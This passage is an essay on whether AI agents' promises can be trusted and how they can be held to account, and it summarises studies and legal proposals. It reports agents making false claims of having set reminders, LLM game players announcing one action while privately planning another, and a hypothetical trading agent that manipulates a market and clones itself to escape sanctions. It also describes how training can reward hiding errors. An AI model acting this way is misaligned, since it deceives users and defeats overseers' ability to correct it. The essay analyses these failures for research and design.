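This feeling helps people only if the robot deserves it. Language models have made the feeling easy to produce, since saying "I will remind you" may be enough, but it is harder to ensure that the reminder comes.

### A promise as a database entry

Computer scientists who study systems made of many interacting agents use a notion of commitment that leaves feelings out. A debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, unless someone with the power to do so releases the debtor. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, follow a 1999 version by Munindar Singh and a later one that adds a time limit. The woman's reminder would look like this:

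| Part | In her case |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The agent, or the company that runs it |
| Creditor | The woman |
| Action | Sending a reminder to renew the permit |
| Condition | It is nine o'clock on Thursday |
| Time limit | Five past nine, say |
| Release | She says that she no longer needs it |

A program can check every part of this commitment. At eight o'clock on Thursday, the agent doesn't have to do anything yet. At six minutes past nine, the agent has broken the commitment if the woman has neither received a reminder nor cancelled it. If she sold the car on Tuesday and told the agent to forget about the permit, the agent hasn't broken the commitment, because she cancelled the reminder.

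The notion of a commitment doesn't settle who the debtor is. If the company replaces the agent on Wednesday, a commitment that names only the agent no longer has a debtor, while one that names the company still stands. But the notion does divide the question of whether an agent will keep its word into smaller ones, and researchers have tested three of these: whether the agent can do what it promised, whose cancellation it accepts, and what it does when it would gain by breaking its word.

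### Can the agent keep it?

A chatbot typically runs only when its user writes to it. Without a scheduler, it can't keep a promise to remind someone at nine on Thursday. Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if the agent has no means of keeping it when it makes it. Other examples are "I'll email you the summary" from an agent without email and "A colleague will call you back" from one that can't contact any colleagues. The browser assistant that offered to remind its user about a hyacinth bulb also made an empty commitment. Developers can detect such promises immediately by comparing the message with what the agent is able to do.

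The researchers gave four small open models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. Failure rates for individual models ranged from about 35% to 60%. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, mainly because it usually said it couldn't do the task.

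The exact failure rates depend on the requests and the grading. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves, including nearly all of those that asked a model to remember something for next time, where models failed most often. On requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands, the open models failed in 26.2% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the responses, including its own, and it labelled responses as empty promises more often than human annotators did. Even if every such disagreement is decided in the models' favour, the open models failed in at least 31.5% of responses to the full set of requests.

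The agents' failure rate fell to 14.8% when they had a scheduler, but they could now fail in a different way, by promising a reminder they were able to send and then not using the scheduler. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. It would explain the woman's missing reminder if her agent had the right tool all along. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never failed this way, though it often asked a question before acting.

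### Who can call it off?

Suppose the woman's agent serves her whole office, and on Tuesday someone tells it to skip her parking reminder. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in situations like this. In a typical episode, an agent promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Then Alice, her manager, a colleague or a bot cancels the booking.

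The researchers score the agents by the rule that only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises has the standing to release the agent from its promise. If a colleague says Alice no longer needs the room, the agent should ask her. If he says the room is closed that day, the agent should check whether it is, because anyone can supply a fact.

Without a policy, two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs on a colleague's direct word, and in 97% and 100% on the manager's. Forgetting explains some of this, since they also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. But GPT-6.1 Sol's behavior clearly depended on who was speaking. It dropped the promise in 86% of runs when the manager merely hinted that the room wasn't needed, and in 22% when a colleague did.

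Smaller models often made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It would write "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then book Maple a few messages later when the agenda was ready. It had lost track of her cancellation rather than disputed her right to cancel.

When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

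The rule about standing is open to dispute. In many offices a manager may cancel a room that a team member asked for. When a model has no policy to follow, Wei and colleagues don't mark it wrong for obeying the manager's direct cancellation or hint. Someone has to tell an agent how much authority managers have in a particular office, because the agent can't work that out from the idea of a promise alone.

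### Does the agent keep it when breaking it pays?

The agents in these two experiments had nothing to gain by breaking their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games where a player could gain by breaking its word. In one game, each player decides whether to volunteer. If at least one player does, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1. If nobody does, everyone loses $5. Each model learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its action privately. Across all six games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

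Many of these departures hurt nobody. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain $1 without costing the others anything. When the models had a chance to gain without harming the group, they took it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when they could only gain at the group's expense. But this classification assumes the other players do what they announced. If both volunteers back out for the same reason and nobody else steps in, everyone loses $5.

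It is doubtful that the models were breaking promises, because the experimenters had assigned the announcements. They told each model what it had "announced" and that its goal was to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own too. But people generally feel less bound by statements that somebody else makes for them. If your boss tells the team, without asking you, that you'll work on Saturday, and you stay at home, you haven't broken a promise. The experiment shows that models told to maximise their payout often give an assigned announcement little weight, but it can't show how they would treat one they had made themselves.

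In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played ten-round games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. How often agents departed from their announcements varied widely between games, from 0% to 61.9% for Claude and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama. In the games where agents did this most, more than 90% of the departures were already in the private plan, which means the agents had usually planned to act differently before they made the announcement, rather than changing their minds afterwards.

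That is insincere, but it isn't always a broken promise. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment than the cheap one and adds $6 to the bill, of which that diner pays only $1.20. Each diner therefore gains $3.80 by ordering it, but each ends up with $2 if they all order it and $3 if they all order the cheap one. Groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one almost every time, and got nearly $3 each. No diner had wanted an assurance that the others would order the expensive dish, so on Scanlon's account the announcements weren't promises. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and got $2 each.

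The problem was more serious in mixed groups. A Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish if the others said they would, while Claude agents ordered the expensive one whatever anybody had said. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 a round and they averaged $2.62. Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to be honest with each other. By the fourth round they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, but this didn't make anyone better off.

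These agents also had instructions to maximise their outcome, and the planning prompt had separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. A reminder agent normally gains nothing by staying silent, but an agent that bargains for a company might have instructions similar to those in these games. Anyone dealing with such an agent should want more assurance than its promise.

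### What the fixes achieved and what they cost

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to stop small models from making promises they couldn't keep. The first was to tell a model the facts about its situation, for instance that it runs only when the user writes. The second added instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third was a program that checked each reply before the user saw it and had the model rewrite any that contained an empty promise, a promise without the necessary tool call, or a false claim.

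| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Increase in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Facts and instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 percentage points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 percentage points |

The facts helped only when the model could do nothing. Instructions helped more, but they made models refuse to set reminders that they could have set. Checking worked best, although it adds a step to every reply and raised needless refusals by 5 points for agents that had a memory tool instead of a scheduler. None of the fixes made the models use the scheduler more reliably. Rewriting only replaces "I'll remind you" with a statement that there will be no reminder, but the woman then at least knows that she needs to set an alarm.

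Whether needless refusals are worth accepting depends on how much a missed reminder costs the user. Suppose she loses $100 when she relies on an empty promise, and a refusal costs her $3 because she has to set an alarm herself. In 100 requests to an agent with a scheduler, the instructions would prevent about 4.4 failures, saving her about $440, and cause at most 8.8 extra refusals, costing her at most about $26. If a failure costs only $5, as with a reminder to water a plant, the instructions would save her only about $22, so the refusals might not be worth it.

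For cancellations, Wei and colleagues first tried a one-paragraph policy. It said that only the person who made a request, or someone they name, may cancel it, and that the agent should check any other cancellation with the requester. The larger models then usually asked Alice instead of dropping the promise. By the strictest standard, the share of episodes handled correctly rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the policy didn't stop the smaller models from booking rooms that Alice had cancelled. It also led Gemma-4-12B to needlessly ask Alice to confirm her own direct cancellation in 44% of runs, up from 3%.

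Reminding an agent whom it owes can make it more likely to carry out a cancelled promise. When the researchers kept showing Gemma a note that listed the promise as open and Alice as its creditor, it carried out cancelled promises 74% of the time, up from 53%. When the note also recorded that the promise had been released, the rate fell to 32%.

An agent can also keep such a record itself. The researchers gave the models a ledger for recording what they had promised, to whom, and whether the promise was still open. Qwen3.5-9B then carried out 6% of cancelled promises instead of 67%, and Gemma carried out 4%. However, when the models had a ledger but no policy, they recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and the ledger made them stick to these wrong entries.

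The two fixes worked best together. GPT-6 Luna got 83% of episodes right with both and 49% with the policy alone. The four open models also did better with both, but only by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### What still needs someone behind it

These results suggest some rules for designers:

- An agent should say that it will do something later only after it has successfully used the tool that will make it happen. Until then, it should ask for whatever it needs or say that it can't help.
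- It should record each promise where the creditor can see it, along with whether the promise is still open and who last changed it.
- It should drop or revive a promise only on the word of someone with standing, and ask the creditor if it isn't sure.
- If it finds out that it can't keep a promise, it should tell the creditor while there is still time to do something else.
- Agents from different companies should settle in advance whether their announcements are binding, because their models may not treat them alike.

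An agent that followed these rules might tell the woman, "I've set a reminder for Thursday at 9:00. You can see it in your list, and nobody else can cancel it." She could plan around the reminder and would usually hear about a problem in time. This arrangement would give her much of what people want from a promise, without requiring the agent to feel guilty or anyone to blame it.

But the company that runs the agent can still change the list. It could stop offering free reminders on Wednesday and delete them all. Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". If the company owes the woman nothing, it is in the same position, since it controls both the agent that made the promise and the record of it. Judged by who can cancel it, the agent's "I will" is then only a statement of what the company currently intends.

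It is a promise only if the company gives up some of that freedom. The company might agree not to delete her reminder without asking her, and to pay her fine if the reminder fails. Michael and Salice point out that people make their commitments credible by signing contracts with penalties, having a reputation to protect, and expecting to feel guilty if they let someone down. A company can at least sign such contracts and have a reputation to protect, while current agents have little to lose.

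Someone also has to settle cases that the record doesn't cover, such as whether the company must pay the whole fine if the reminder arrives at 9:20 and the permit office's website is down by then. The company could let an agent decide and send the refund, but the agent's authority and the money would both come from the company. If the company doesn't want to take on that much responsibility for a free reminder, its agent can write, "I've set a reminder, but please keep a backup."

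## Whether alignment requires an AI system that can be held to account

An AI agent's promise can be worth having if a company guarantees it, even though the agent can't answer for breaking it. But under premise (4), the guarantee isn't enough to make the agent aligned, because an AI system is aligned only if it can be a party to moral cooperation. By the first two premises, others must be able to blame such a party, and it must be able to answer for what it does.

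### Norms that nobody wrote down

The best case for premise (4) starts with situations that no rule covers. Suppose a client rings the office and asks why the woman's colleague is missing a meeting. His shared calendar shows he is at a fertility clinic, and no policy forbids reading it out. A new receptionist who told the client would notice the silence in the room, feel embarrassed and never do it again, and everyone who overheard would learn from it too. The woman's agent can also read the calendar, and if it has a rule about medical records, that rule wouldn't cover a calendar entry.

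On this argument, written rules work among people because the people who apply them feel uneasy when a rule gives a bad answer or none at all. An AI system gets the written rules but lacks this unease. More training text helps only partly, because people write down what is easy to put into words, and much of what keeps them in line is unspoken, such as a disapproving look or not being invited to something.

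The pressure also comes from people who have nothing to gain. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, players gave up money to punish free riders and got nothing back. Cooperation held up when players could punish and collapsed otherwise. So people can trust strangers without knowing what they are thinking, because a whole group will notice if someone strays, and its disapproval hurts. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent doesn't feel that hurt.

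Darwall's work offers another argument for the same conclusion. If the receptionist sees that her colleague could rightly complain, she has a reason to keep quiet even if there is no rule and no one is listening. A system that merely conforms has no such reason, so it may not behave well in situations its training didn't cover. AI researchers call one version of this goal misgeneralisation. The training examples fit more than one goal, the system learns the wrong one, and it pursues that goal competently when conditions change. For example, an agent that developers rewarded for giving callers full answers may have learned to tell callers everything.

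This argument is right that rules don't cover every case and that somebody has to notice when a system goes wrong in a case they miss. But a model can learn more from text than the argument assumes. Novels, advice columns and online quarrels are full of people objecting to this sort of small betrayal, and a model trained on them may well treat the clinic appointment as private.

Correction can also work without causing the system discomfort. If the colleague complains and the developers change how the agent handles calendars, his complaint has upheld the norm. People who make the argument generally accept that today's systems behave tolerably because humans correct them from outside. This is a large concession, because it implies that AI systems need correction but perhaps don't need to be hurt by it.

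Giving an AI the capacity to be hurt might even be dangerous. People who fear exclusion usually depend on the group that might exclude them. An agent that wanted to survive but didn't depend on people in this way would have a motive to deceive them and resist being switched off.

### A flawless assistant that feels nothing

An assistant could send every reminder, keep its user's clinic appointment private, refuse to help one user cheat another, and stop when its user tells it to, all without any capacity for guilt. If alignment means acting as people intend and with due regard for their interests, this assistant seems to be aligned. Like a bridge, which can be safe without feeling anything, it should not be judged misaligned just because it would feel nothing if it failed.

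A defender of premise (4) can reply that the assistant's record doesn't show how it would treat a complaint. Suppose it makes its first mistake in ten years, and when the woman objects, it carries on as if she hadn't spoken. It would be like Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's foot but answers to nobody. She could reasonably say that its habits had happened to suit her but it never had due regard for her.

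This is a good reply. Due regard for people plausibly includes taking their complaints seriously, at least for a system with enough discretion to treat them badly. A spam filter can be aligned without doing so. But taking a complaint seriously doesn't require guilt or being a fitting target of resentment. The assistant has to check whether the complaint is justified, change its behavior if it is, and explain why if it isn't. It could also pass the complaint to a person who can correct the assistant.

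So premise (4) is too strong as a claim about what alignment means. A weaker claim survives: the people an AI system affects need some way to object that changes what the system does.

Accountability might still be a means to alignment, and the flawless assistant can't test that because nothing goes wrong. Two other cases can:

- The woman's agent tidies her diary and cancels what looks like a duplicate hospital booking. It was her father's knee operation, and he waits four more months in pain. The developers had tested the agent thoroughly, the company had monitored it, and she had followed the instructions. The cause was an interaction between two calendar systems that no reasonable test would have found.
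- An agent that trades with its own money manipulates a market. By the time a court freezes its account, forty copies of it are trading under other names.

### Living with animals

People already live safely with animals that can't be held to account for what they do. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, which now seems absurd. A guide dog leads its owner across a busy road without understanding why traffic rules matter. Breeders selected its ancestors for their temperament, trainers taught it what to do, and a person is responsible for it. Domestication may therefore be a better model for alignment than building machines with a human kind of morality. People would write, debate and revise the rules, and AI systems would only have to learn to follow them.

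How strict the rules should be depends on the kind of system, who relies on it and where it is used. A robot that looks after people with dementia needs tighter limits than one that welds car doors, because its users can't easily protect themselves. Some systems, like some animals, may be too dangerous to keep at all.

On this approach, the flawless assistant is aligned, just as a good guide dog is safe. It can also deal with the father's operation. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if she had no reason to expect it, and a similar rule could make the company compensate the father for his four months of pain. He would still have nobody to blame, like someone whose well-trained horse bolts.

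The trading agent is much harder to deal with in this way. Domestication relied on people controlling which animals bred, but the agent can make forty copies of itself in a morning. The comparison supports keeping such a system from getting loose, but doesn't help much once the system is loose.

Treating an AI system like a dog could also lead people to ignore objections worth hearing. If the system could point out that a rule is unfair, which a dog can't do, they would miss the objection even if they were right to keep the final decision for themselves.

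### Holding people to account

If an AI agent can't be held to account for harm, people still can be. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe how existing law divides responsibility. Product liability covers developers, negligence and the duty of care cover organisations that deploy a system, and contributory negligence covers users. This gives each group a reason to prevent the harms it can.

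Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made all the decisions. To deal with this case, a court needs to find out who decided what and what they knew, but it doesn't need to decide whether an algorithm can be blameworthy.

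Sometimes nobody answers for what an AI agent does, even though many people were involved. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, that submitted a change to a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Its operator remained unidentified for more than a week, and the software's licence disclaimed liability. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts, but people can change it. For instance, a website could require a named operator before it lets an agent post.

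Naming someone as responsible isn't enough if that person can't do anything. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility. An employee who has to approve 2,000 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and will be a convenient person to blame when a decision turns out badly.

The father's case is different because everybody did their job. This is a responsibility gap, and some philosophers fear such gaps will undermine morality and the law. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI systems can't be responsible and that gaps arise where people use them, but denies that AI is their source or makes things significantly worse. People already have to come to terms with harm done by small children and animals. Even when there is a clear culprit, an apology often doesn't repair the damage, and nobody can demand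 real remorse. On this view, human responsibility practices matter because they reduce harm, repair it and help people cooperate. AI systems don't prevent any of that, and developers can often reform a faulty system more easily than anyone can reform a person.

Gogoshin also draws on the philosopher Bruce Waller, who described workplaces that found and fixed the deeper causes of problems instead of blaming individual workers. For AI, Gogoshin wants the people with a stake in a system to take charge before anyone deploys it. They would know how often and how badly it fails, and would agree that its benefits justify the risk.

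A no-blame inquiry suits the father quite well. He needs an early date for his operation, some money, and a repair to the calendar systems, and finding a culprit would add little. The inquiry would suit him much less if the company had known about the fault for a year and not fixed it. He would then want someone to answer for it, and someone at the company could. Such an inquiry still needs accountable people, because otherwise nobody has to act on what it finds.

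Holding humans accountable works least well for the trading agent. The threat of a penalty might have made whoever released it more careful. But if that person has died or is hiding behind shell companies, nobody can be penalized or made to stop the copies.

### Giving the agent a status of its own

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) worry most about agents without an identifiable owner. They propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. A court could then sanction an agent without anyone giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

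They compare this to maritime law. Ships can do a lot of damage while their owners are far away, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay the claim, which works without anyone supposing that the ship feels guilty.

To be held to account, an agent would need a stable identity that others can find and assets a court could seize. Leibo and colleagues suggest that registrars could issue credentials to agents, and that companies supplying the underlying models could refuse to run an agent whose registration had been revoked. They also draw on Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a fund to trade with and was liable only up to the value of that fund. An AI agent could similarly be required to hold capital or insurance against the harm it might do.

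If that fund is too small, the owner has no financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $200,000 of damage, and a safeguard that costs $500 a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is well worth buying, since it prevents an average of $2,000 of damage a year. But if claims are limited to a $10,000 fund, it saves the owner only $100 a year, which is less than it costs. The fund would have to be larger than $50,000 for the owner to save money by buying the safeguard. A status for agents could therefore leave victims worse off if it replaced the owner's liability instead of adding to it.

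If the fund is big enough, this is probably the best arrangement for the father, who could get his money without proving that anyone was careless. A registration number would not make the flawless assistant any better aligned, because the status affects only what happens after a failure.

Sanctions work on people partly because they can't easily change their identity, but the trading agent might be able to. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as a company can close to escape its debts and reopen under another name. They suggest recording each agent's ancestry, so that copies inherit its reputation, and putting new agents on probation. In one version, the agents that supervise the offender also face a penalty, which gives them a reason to watch it. This would imitate some of the group pressure that keeps people in line.

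Leibo and colleagues assume that the underlying models come from a few identifiable companies. An agent that runs on a model anyone can download doesn't need those companies' permission. It may still need a bank account and customers, so the scheme could work reasonably well if banks and other businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The scheme would fail against a system that can steal or forge the credentials it needs.

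### When no penalty works

A system that nobody can punish would defeat any arrangement that relies on penalties after the event. This gives defenders of premise (4) perhaps their best argument. People would need such a system to stop when they object, and to do so because it accepts that they are entitled to object. An answerable system would stop for that reason, without being afraid of anything.

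The ability to be held to account would be especially valuable in a system that meant well but was wrong about what is good for people. If it ignored everyone's objections, it would keep making the same mistake.

But the system's disposition to listen and stop is what would protect people here, and premise (4) holds only if a system must be a party to mutual accountability to have that disposition, which nobody has shown. Developers can try to train a system to accept correction, test whether it stops even when it has arguments for continuing, and restrict what it can access until they have good evidence that it does. These methods may fail, and a very capable system might behave well only while it is being tested, but a system that seemed answerable could pretend in the same way.

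The trading agent therefore shows why alignment has to come before deployment, while there is still time to correct the system, but it doesn't show that people must be able to fittingly blame an aligned system.

### Would answerability be enough?

Most people who commit fraud can understand a complaint, feel guilty and apologise. So an AI system could have every ability that accountability requires and still be badly misaligned. Accountability also tends to improve people after they have done something wrong, which helps little if the first wrong is irreparable.

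The prospect of blame can make behaviour worse. Gogoshin notes that people who face sanctions, even just disapproval, often hide their mistakes or find a scapegoat. Training could teach an AI agent to do the same. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for each error it admits and 30 for each hidden error that people find. If people find one in five hidden errors, the agent loses an average of 6 points for each error it hides, so training will favour hiding.

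Developers could fix this by finding more than a third of the hidden errors, raising the penalty for hiding one above 50 points, or taking away fewer than 6 points for an admission. The last is probably the easiest, and it resembles the no-blame approach. The agent would still have a reason to avoid errors, but it would have more reason to report them than to hide them. That incentive matters more for the woman's next reminder than whether the agent would deserve her anger.

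### What people's blame can reveal

People will probably keep blaming AI systems whatever philosophers conclude. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that this is dangerous, because the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily the companies that make them can dodge responsibility.

Killoran and Park share this worry and agree that AI systems can't be responsible, but they think people who dismiss such blame as scapegoating lose useful information. They distinguish three kinds of blame, which point to different failures. If the woman's father says, "I have no idea why it cancelled my operation", he is pointing to a lack of explanation. If he says, "I tried to stop it and couldn't", the system has taken too much control away from people. If he says, "It should never be able to cancel an operation", he thinks it crossed a moral line, and a better explanation won't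 satisfy him. Each complaint also suggests whom to question next, such as the designers about the missing explanation or the company about the missing override.

This is sensible advice for interpreting complaints, but complaints are a poor sample of failures. If the families are right that fewer than 1% of UnitedHealth's patients would appeal, a company that waited for people to blame its algorithm would hear from almost none of those it had harmed. Blame also depends on whose story people hear first. In the OpenClaw case, the maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Most of those comments were in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog.

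A company should therefore also check a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about, and it can't end its inquiry by concluding that the AI was to blame. Killoran and Park's opinion piece doesn't test whether organisations that interpret blame as they do find faults any sooner. But trying their approach has little downside, provided that people outside the company can also see the complaints. Otherwise the company could collect them, call them feedback and change nothing.

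### When an AI system objects to its user

All these complaints come from people. If accountability were mutual, AI systems would be able to complain about people as well.

Lange and colleagues suggest that an agent could urge a user who is planning an attack to think again, besides keeping its distance or refusing a request. They recommend starting with mild responses and becoming firmer only if the behaviour is serious or continues. What counts as rude differs between cultures, so the same outburst might call for patience in one place and a cooler tone in another.

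Their reasons all concern effects on people, not any wrong done to the agent. Users might harm themselves if nothing ever pushes back, get used to treating others as they treat the agent, or use it to hurt someone else. A friend who goes quiet after an insult usually minds the insult, but the agent's designers chose its cooler tone for the sake of the user and others. So the agent can enforce norms without blaming the user. At most, it can pass on someone else's demand. If it refuses to make a fake pornographic picture of the user's classmate, the classmate is the one with a claim against the user.

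Anthropic's rule seems closer to blame, because it covers how people treat the AI system itself. Under Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published in October, new terms on abusive behaviour towards its models apply from 12 November. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the policy bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", and only in extreme cases. Users may still swear at Claude in frustration, write dark fiction with it or test it for research.

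There are two ways of enforcing the rule, and they involve different parties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says that the company may warn users who break its rules, or limit or end their access. If it does so over cruelty to Claude, Anthropic makes the demand, and a suspended user must satisfy Anthropic to regain access.

The other way is for Claude to end the conversation, which Goa describes as the means of enforcement. Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to do this as a last resort, after refusing and trying to change the subject. They are not supposed to do it if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Here the AI system does act, but ending the conversation may be only partner choice, like a client fish switching cleaners. To blame someone in the sense that matters for premise (2) is to ask them for an answer, and the user can't give one in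 a conversation that has ended.

Claude could also write, "You have no right to treat me like this." That would have the form of a demand, but the words alone don't show that Claude believes it has been wronged, any more than a chatbot's "I'm sorry" shows remorse.

A rule against pointless cruelty to Claude doesn't require Claude to be able to blame anyone. Laws against cruelty protect dogs, which can't accuse anyone, and in Leibo and colleagues' terms, people can have obligations *to* something that has none in return. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%. That is weak evidence, but even a small chance could be a reason to forbid such cruelty, though it would not make Claude a party to mutual accountability.

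An AI system would come closer to blaming its users if it asked them for an apology, told a good apology from a bad one, and treated them differently afterwards. Developers should be careful about building such a system. Leibo and colleagues warn that companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems seem vulnerable and dependent. If a companion chatbot sounded hurt whenever a lonely user tried to cancel a subscription, the user might feel guilty and keep paying, although the chatbot had no claim on them.
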